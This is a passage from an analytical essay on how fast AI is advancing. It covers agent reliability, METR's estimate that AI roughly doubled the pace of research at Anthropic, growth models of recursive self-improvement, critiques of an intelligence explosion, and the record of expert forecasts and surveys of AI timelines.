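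Agents therefore seem to have gained range faster than reliability, which limits how well they can work independently. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 11 percent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 25 percent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

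METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models' judgement is improving too, from a lower starting point, though METR expects the rate of improvement to remain hard to measure.

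### Learning on the job

Another objection is that current models do not learn from their own experience, so agents must use notes to carry anything from one session to the next. Within a session, however, models now learn well. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The software vendor MindStudio points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison were tested under less favourable conditions. The team behind the benchmark called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning, but not proof of general intelligence.

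None of this replaces months of experience in one job. METR compares AI with skilled people who know nothing about the project beforehand, such as new employees. Naam reports an estimate that someone who knows the project well may do the same task up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might take an experienced employee one hour. People close much of this gap by staying in the job, but a model with fixed weights has to do it through notes.

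An employer's AI improves from year to year because companies release better models every few months. But the improvement comes from the maker's training, and what an agent learns in one office usually stays in that office's files. Recent results have weakened this objection less than the other one.

### Thresholds passed and not passed

No system has clearly reached the strictest version of the lowest threshold, which is matching a well-educated adult in all ten mental abilities, because one of the ten is storing long-term memories. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a looser definition. He asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and therefore most actual jobs.

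AI has surpassed the best experts at finding some kinds of mathematical proof and matched professional teams at forecasting, but it has not surpassed the best experts at research planning and design. It has helped to solve hundreds of long-open problems since September, so it may already be fair to ask whether it outperforms humanity working together at proving theorems. It has no comparable record across the other sciences. AI has also beaten experts at persuasion in short encounters, but nobody has shown that it can match the most socially skilled people over months of cooperation.

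Current AI systems are further from the thresholds of autonomy. Agents can act for long periods without step-by-step instruction, but people chose the task in every test described here, so good results can't show that a machine would choose its own goals. No AI system obtains its own power, chips and repairs for years without human support. No system does all the work of building a better successor either, and OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its research.

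## Whether AI that improves AI speeds up progress

An AI system can speed up progress in AI by helping people build a better successor, which then helps them more. Good's intelligence explosion is an extreme version of this loop, in which machines do all the designing. A weaker loop might raise the pace of research once but not keep raising it, or its effect might fade as the remaining problems get harder.

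### How the loop works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a new model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is much weaker at judging which goals are worth pursuing.

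Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more and better research work.
2. This work increases the total research effort, which also includes the computing power that experiments use.
3. The extra effort produces a more capable model.

The loop in which AI speeds up AI research can weaken at any stage. A new model might let ten engineers prepare as many experiments as forty could before. But if they have enough chips to run only 50% more experiments than last year, most of the extra preparation is wasted. And if earlier teams have already tried the most promising ideas, the experiments they do run will bring little improvement.

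### A simple growth model

One equation can represent all three stages together:

dC/dt = k · C^p

Here C is the AI's capability, dC/dt is how fast it improves, and k is a constant. The power p measures the strength of the loop. If p is zero, capability has no effect on the pace of research. The higher p is, the more each improvement speeds up the next. Roodman used an equation of the same form for the world economy.

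In the table, capability starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so all three versions begin at the same speed.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no finite value |
| 10 | 12.25 | 148 | – |

The differences come from the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to C^(p − 1). When p is 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles every 17 months. When p is 1.5, growth is hyperbolic, because every doubling of capability raises the growth rate by 41 percent. The doublings take 14 months, then 10, then 7, and the entire infinite series fits into four years. When p is 0.5, the doublings take 20 months, then 28, then 40. Capability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

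A value of p just above 1 would not make capability explode suddenly. With p at 1.01 and the same starting speed, it would take 200 years to become infinite. In practice, p would fall as machines approached physical limits or ran short of chips. The question is whether p is well above 1 now and could stay there long enough for machines to far surpass people.

### Whether good ideas run out

In a 1998 exchange over Vinge's paper, Robin Hanson objected that people usually make the easy improvements first. A more intelligent designer therefore starts with a harder problem and may make no more progress than the previous designer did.

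The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the decline in research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Moore's law held from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end the chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace. Research productivity also fell in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

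These findings don't rule out an explosion, because AI researchers might become more productive as AI improves, whereas human researchers don't become more productive as chips get denser. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. If AI research gets harder at the same rate, p is above 1 whenever a doubling of capability raises the AI's research output by more than 15 percent.

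Suppose the AI's output rises by 30 percent with each doubling, and the first doubling takes a year. The next takes 1.15/1.30 of a year, or about 10.6 months, and the one after that takes 9.4 months. The whole series ends in just under nine years. If output rises by only 10 percent each time, the doublings take 12 months, then 12.5, then 13.1, so progress slows.

Moore's law is a favourable example for people who expect an intelligence explosion. For the whole American economy, the same economists estimate that each doubling of productivity makes the next one take more than eight times as much research. To overcome that, AI would have to become more than eight times as productive at research with every doubling. Nobody yet knows whether AI research is more like chip design or the rest of the economy.

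Another answer to Hanson is that discoveries can open up new easy gains. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier rather than from extra effort. His example is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and gets a reward for success. Companies that adopted it on a large scale made rapid gains that hadn't been available before. But such discoveries are unpredictable, and the easy gains from a new method also run out.

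#### Thorstad's case

David Thorstad builds on these findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He points out that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue through many rounds of self-improvement. He regards the claim that this will happen as extraordinary and thinks its supporters must provide the evidence. Besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas, he cites bottlenecks, physical limits, and the small gains from extra computing power. He argues that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in performance.

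The chess example is weaker than it looks because of how chess ratings work. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. So if a program gains rating points at a steady rate, its progress is linear when measured by rating but exponential when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. Weather forecasts are better evidence for Thorstad, since people do care about how many days ahead a forecast is reliable.

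His demand for evidence of many rounds is harder to answer. Supporters can reply that the explosion needn't last long, because ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger. But they still need a reason to expect ten doublings, and reasoning about the first one doesn't provide it.

### Whether fast minds have to wait

Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure among the futurists known as extropians, raised a different objection in the same 1998 exchange. He argued that superintelligent machines would still be part of an economy, so they would need money and equipment and would depend on people and institutions that move at their usual speed. They would also have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to open, so progress would not speed up as much as their thinking did.

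Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 55 spent on work that AI can do twelve times as fast and 45 spent waiting for training runs, deliveries and decisions. With AI, the 55 days shrink to fewer than 5, so the project takes about 50 days and the pace doubles. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 45 days of waiting would remain, so the pace could never rise above about 2.2 times the original.

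More's argument applies more weakly to AI research than to most science. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, but AI researchers experiment on computers, where they can test many ideas on small models before training a large one. AI can also take over some of the slow parts, such as deciding what to try next, and use the same chips more efficiently. In the example, cutting the waiting time from 45 days to 10 would raise the pace to nearly seven times the original.

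Some ideas work only on large models, however, so small experiments can't replace all large ones. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power may still slow research, particularly if much progress depends on methods that become useful only at a new scale. Better software can't quickly produce new chip factories, which take years to build.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is at a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and model test scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. Outsiders had never had this much access to the company's research process.

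The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation includes unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

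Before they saw the data, METR's staff thought a marked speed-up was unlikely because they expected diminishing returns and a dependence on computing power to prevent it. Most of them now believe Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

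METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power each year, but that growth had not sped up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted so long.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times without AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

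Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, using Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. They may be exaggerating, and they may be comparing their speed with doing the same tasks by hand, though they wouldn't have bothered with many of those tasks before. But their estimate can also be right even if the overall gain is much smaller. A twelvefold gain on a little more than half of the work doubles the overall pace, as in the example of the 100-day project.

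Code output also overstates productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors add eight times as much code a day to its shared software as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

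People still directed the research. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mostly from AI assisting them, and much less from AI working on its own, though METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

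#### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said this evidence was commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

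The evidence available to outsiders depends on awkward analytical choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The lower figure would make sense if Anthropic had simply been behind before. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early progress among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. It also points out that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.

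The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates rose further in the most recent data and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects outside the tests. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, so this conclusion is weaker than its finding that the pace has risen.

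The study also bears on Anthropic's commitments under its safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Meeting it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Just before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently reach the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that it already had. METR was a little more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

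### The fall in pretraining loss

A second sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI and doesn't depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text kept out of the training data and measure its errors as loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better.

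OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's models on its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce the company's breakthroughs in mathematics. In the usual units, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 40 percent, and 0.76 means 47 percent. Any model already predicts the easiest tokens well, so even a gain that sounds this small may come from predictions that require an understanding of what the code does.

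Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is a striking change, but it is weaker evidence for a feedback loop than METR's study, because OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If OpenAI is right, the loop may just be starting to affect pretraining, and most of the sevenfold change has other causes.

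The old rate was also unusually low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During those years, OpenAI's progress came mainly from what it did after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason step by step. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. This explanation fits the timing of the change without assuming that AI sped up the research. It also implies that the rate should fall again once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

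The measure itself has two problems. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Also, no model can reach a loss of zero, because some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how close to zero a model can get. OpenAI expects progress to look slower near that floor, even if each small improvement then brings a larger gain in ability. Loss could therefore improve at a steady rate while models' abilities grow faster and faster, and a faster improvement in loss doesn't show how much more models can do.

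### The 2026 debate over an imminent explosion

METR's study appeared during a debate that Naam (2026) had opened with *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an article on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, summarises his case. Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He expected each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the last, and thought further acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that progress had sped up.

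The last of these points is now out of date. Naam later acknowledged that the public record shows an acceleration at Anthropic, but he attributed much of it to the company catching up with its rivals. The estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, gives this explanation some support, but it is still above 1, so catching up would explain only part of the change.

His first point is also somewhat weaker now. If most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, AI doesn't have to complete long tasks alone to double the pace. A researcher can hand over fifty short tasks a day and connect the results herself. Naam's evidence is more relevant to acceleration beyond that. Once the short tasks take almost no time, going faster depends on the long, messy ones, where the agents are still unreliable.

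#### Rising costs

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have quantified the diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Naam reports that, in their findings, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

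This can be true even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on things other than training compute, such as experiments, staff and running AI agents. Spending on AI agents is itself part of the loop, because it pays for the AI's research work. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the extra money bought, which Anthropic has not published.

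Ideas can get harder to find without slowing progress, provided that research effort grows fast enough, as it did during forty years of Moore's law. Garicano and Imas have good evidence that returns are diminishing. To rule out an intelligence explosion, they would also need to show that AI's contribution to research grows more slowly than the difficulty of finding ideas. Their model is relevant to this, but any estimate of how fast AI's contribution grows has to rely on the few years in which it has been substantial.

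Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion in capabilities is "already happening". They mean that AI is rapidly becoming able to do much more, which could happen without AI improving itself. They doubt that the economy will grow nearly as fast, and expect growth of perhaps 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years.

#### The comparison with mathematics

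Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers, replies to the sceptics in a passage quoted by Noahpinion. He recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI excels at, because both contain many overlooked results that an extremely persistent worker could find. If he is right, AI could quickly go from helping modestly with its own development to doing it far better than people.

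OpenAI makes a similar comparison. In its post, it notes that simple insights in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and says that many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. It concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

Ideas for training better models are much harder to test than mathematical proofs. Software can check a proof with little computation, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. An idea for training a better model may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one, and each large experiment uses chips that other projects could use. Trying thousands of approaches would therefore take much more computing power than it does in mathematics.

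The comparison also supports a sudden jump in AI's ability to do research better than it supports an explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next. AI became very good at mathematics because companies trained better models, and its proofs did little to make the next model better at proving things. Patel's argument gives a good reason to expect a jump, which would strengthen the first stage of Davidson's loop. Whether the jump would then lead to an explosion depends on how many overlooked results there are and how much harder the rest are to find.

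Hanson remains unconvinced. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gives other possible explanations for the doubled pace. It could be a one-time jump, or the companies could have tuned their models to the measures or shifted computing power towards reinforcement learning. He also doubts that accelerating gains would transform society soon if they were mostly confined to mathematics and coding.

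Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a precedent for a one-time jump, a speed-up that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when companies began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering. Three of the four measures it examined showed an acceleration. The fourth, a coding test that gave models only five attempts and no tools, did not, possibly because companies had not trained models for those conditions. A change in method can evidently raise the pace for a while, at least on the tasks it suits, without AI helping with the research.

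### From a doubled pace to an explosion

AI could double the pace of progress without making the pace keep rising. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 20. If AI's help stays at its present level, they will keep gaining 20 points a year, and a chart of their scores will be a steeper straight line. If the pace instead doubles after every 20 points, the first 20 will still take a year, so the two charts will look the same at the end of that year. But the next 20 points will take six months and the 20 after that three months, so the models would go through infinitely many such steps in two years.

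The second pattern underlies Cotra's warning that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's data can't yet show whether it does, because they contain only a slower period of about 19 months and a faster one of about a year. That is enough to establish that the slope changed, but it provides little evidence about whether the slope keeps changing.

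Davidson took the study as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but he changed his estimate of how likely an explosion is only moderately. He concluded from the doubling that a small gain in capability can bring a large gain in research work. The doubling also ruled out the strictest version of More's objection, that extra research work makes hardly any difference unless computing power speeds up too. But a shortage of computing power could still slow the loop later, and he is unsure whether an explosion will happen. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

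Measuring the pace of progress over several generations of models, with computing power held constant, would show whether an explosion was under way. One way to do this is to track how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed level of capability. If better methods cut that requirement to a third of its previous level every year, progress in methods would be fast but steady. If the requirement fell to a third in the first year, a ninth of that in the second and an eighty-first of that in the third, the rate of improvement would be doubling annually. If the company had also kept its staff and its computing budget for experiments level, the most likely cause would be the improvement in AI itself.

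No leading company will keep its budget fixed just to measure AI's contribution, so analysts will have to estimate the effect of extra chips and people and subtract it from total progress. A randomised trial would make this easier. A company could give its newest model to half of its research teams, leave the others with last year's model for a few months, and compare how much each group improved the next system. Repeating the trial with each new generation would show whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the problems were getting harder.

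## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Nobody has run such a trial, so people usually ask experts when machines will reach human-level intelligence. Experts have been predicting dates since 1950, and enough of those dates have passed to give some idea of how reliable the predictions are.

### Dated forecasts

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would be able to fool 30 percent of judges after five minutes of typed conversation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do all human work.

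When Vinge gave his own dates in 1993, he knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed this out to him. A prediction of "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if each new enthusiast counts from the present, so Vinge named calendar years. In 2003 he wrote that the range still seemed reasonable to him.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
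|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer fools 30 percent of judges by about 2000 | Missed its date, came true later |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Right about 2005, open until 2030 |
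| Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | Open, depends on the version of the test |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open, with no clear test |
| Smart, 2001 | The singularity in 20 to 140 years | Too broad to judge |
| Smart, 2003 | The singularity in about 2060 | Open, with no clear test |

Simon's forecast is the clearest failure, because machines still can't do all human work four decades after his deadline. Good's is harder to judge, because a single miss hardly counts against a forecast made with 55 percent confidence. But no machine in 2000 came anywhere near Good's standard, so he probably should have assigned a much lower probability.

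Kurzweil kept both of his dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Whether he is right about 2029 may depend on who runs the test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations, well above Turing's figure. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a stricter test, requiring two-hour interviews. His date for the singularity is harder to check because nobody has a scale for measuring the increases in intelligence he predicts. In 2005 he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and in 2024 he wrote of expanding human intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI.

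Smart's first range runs from 2021 to 2141, so few people now alive could see it fail.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to examine all forecasts about AI, rather than a few famous ones that could be chosen to suit an argument. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for machines that think about as well as people.

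Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. The method required a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later and cleaner version of the collection, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same thing.

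The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven forecasters chose dates after 2100. About a third of the predictions were for dates 16 to 25 years away. Such a date is convenient for the forecaster, who can claim to be working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered that share only weak evidence that experts favour such dates.

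They found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasters picked a date within five years of their own expected death. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how far away they predicted AI to be.

#### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. A researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2040 has never seen such a system and can't check the prediction the next day, as a weather forecaster can.

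They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a large but familiar job will take, such as making a video game, but are much worse at estimating when someone will have a new idea. Forecasts that AI will arrive once computers match the brain treat the problem as grind, usually without showing that no new ideas are needed.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would settle it, and Armstrong and Sotala thought its age hinted that a solution wasn't near. An AI helped to prove it fourteen years later, so their guess was poor, though the result supports their point that insight is hard to predict.

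#### The spreadsheet error

The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's intuition with no further reasons. That label appeared on 62 predictions, which matches the number of experts in the paper.

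As a result, an expert who gave an argument could end up among the non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post and remarked that Grace could find it only because the data were public. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), had already repeated the claim.

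The results change when the forecasters are grouped by occupation. The medians below come from AI Impacts and cover predictions made since 2000. Armstrong calculated the percentages for Grace's post.

| Group | Median date | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
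| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The samples behind those medians are tiny, with only six futurists and six others. Still, the 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher is interesting. People who work on general intelligence may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon. The data can't separate these explanations.

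Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions already proved wrong looked like the rest, and wrongly inferred from this that recent ones probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts have shorter timelines on average than the whole set, even though everyone has kept the same forecasting habits, so a match between the two would mean that those habits had changed.

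### Surveys of researchers

People who publish forecasts usually have something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that their dates for AI were roughly a decade earlier than those that similar people gave in surveys. All six public forecasts from before 1980 in its dataset put the arrival of AI within thirty years. But when the British computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, the median answer was fifty years, though his form seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty. The field's well-known early optimism may have been more common among its spokesmen than among researchers in general.

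In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Vincent Müller asked 549 people when there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer among the 170 who replied (31 percent) was 2040. About two-thirds of the replies came from people at two sets of conferences, one on the philosophy of AI and one on general intelligence, so the sample was weighted towards people who already took the question seriously.

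Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a much broader survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, took part. Their main question was when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the 50 percent date was 2060.

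A 15 percent response rate is a problem only if the people who didn't respond think differently from those who did. Grace and colleagues offered each participant $50 and kept the invitation vague about the subject, so that people would not reply just because they had strong views. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive. So enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the survey, but most of the answers can't have come from long reflection.

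The same researchers were doubtful about an intelligence explosion. They were asked about the argument that technology could advance more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10 percent within two years of reaching human level, and 60 percent within thirty years.

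The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allowed the system to cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. The institute's summary gives no response rate.

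The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047.

| Survey | Who replied | What machines must be able to do | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, early 1970s | 63 researchers | Match adult human intelligence | About 50 years away |
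| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people (31%) | Most human professions | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 researchers (17%) | Every task | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 researchers (15%) | Every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last date, 2050, is the year by which the experts gave the system a 50 percent chance of arriving, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80 percent, so the median answers imply a 40 percent overall chance by 2050. The conditional chance rises to 75 percent by 2065, or 60 percent overall. The overall chance therefore passes 50 percent in the late 2050s, seven or eight years after the date that most reports of the survey would quote. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine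 exactly.

### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked about the same events in two ways. They gave half of the respondents a probability and asked for a date ("in how many years will there be a 50 percent chance?"), and gave the other half a date and asked for a probability ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). The first group expected human-level machines in 17 years and the second in 34. Because the split was random, the 17-year difference comes from the wording, not from what either group knew about AI.

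A larger gap appeared when some respondents answered a question about jobs instead of tasks. They expected machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. This makes little sense, because a job consists of tasks. The gap may be partly because these respondents had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs could have made it harder to imagine that machines will soon do everything.

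A third version asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they joined it. Extrapolating from their answers at the same rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years. The same survey therefore supports dates in the early 2040s, in 2047 or in the next century, depending on the question.

Readers can also misinterpret the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no fourth option for people who thought all three unlikely. It asked members to predict how the panel would later judge events, but at first reported their answers as ordinary probabilities. Someone who expects 25 percent of the panel to call progress rapid may still be quite sure that it won't be rapid. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after readers pointed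 out the error.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

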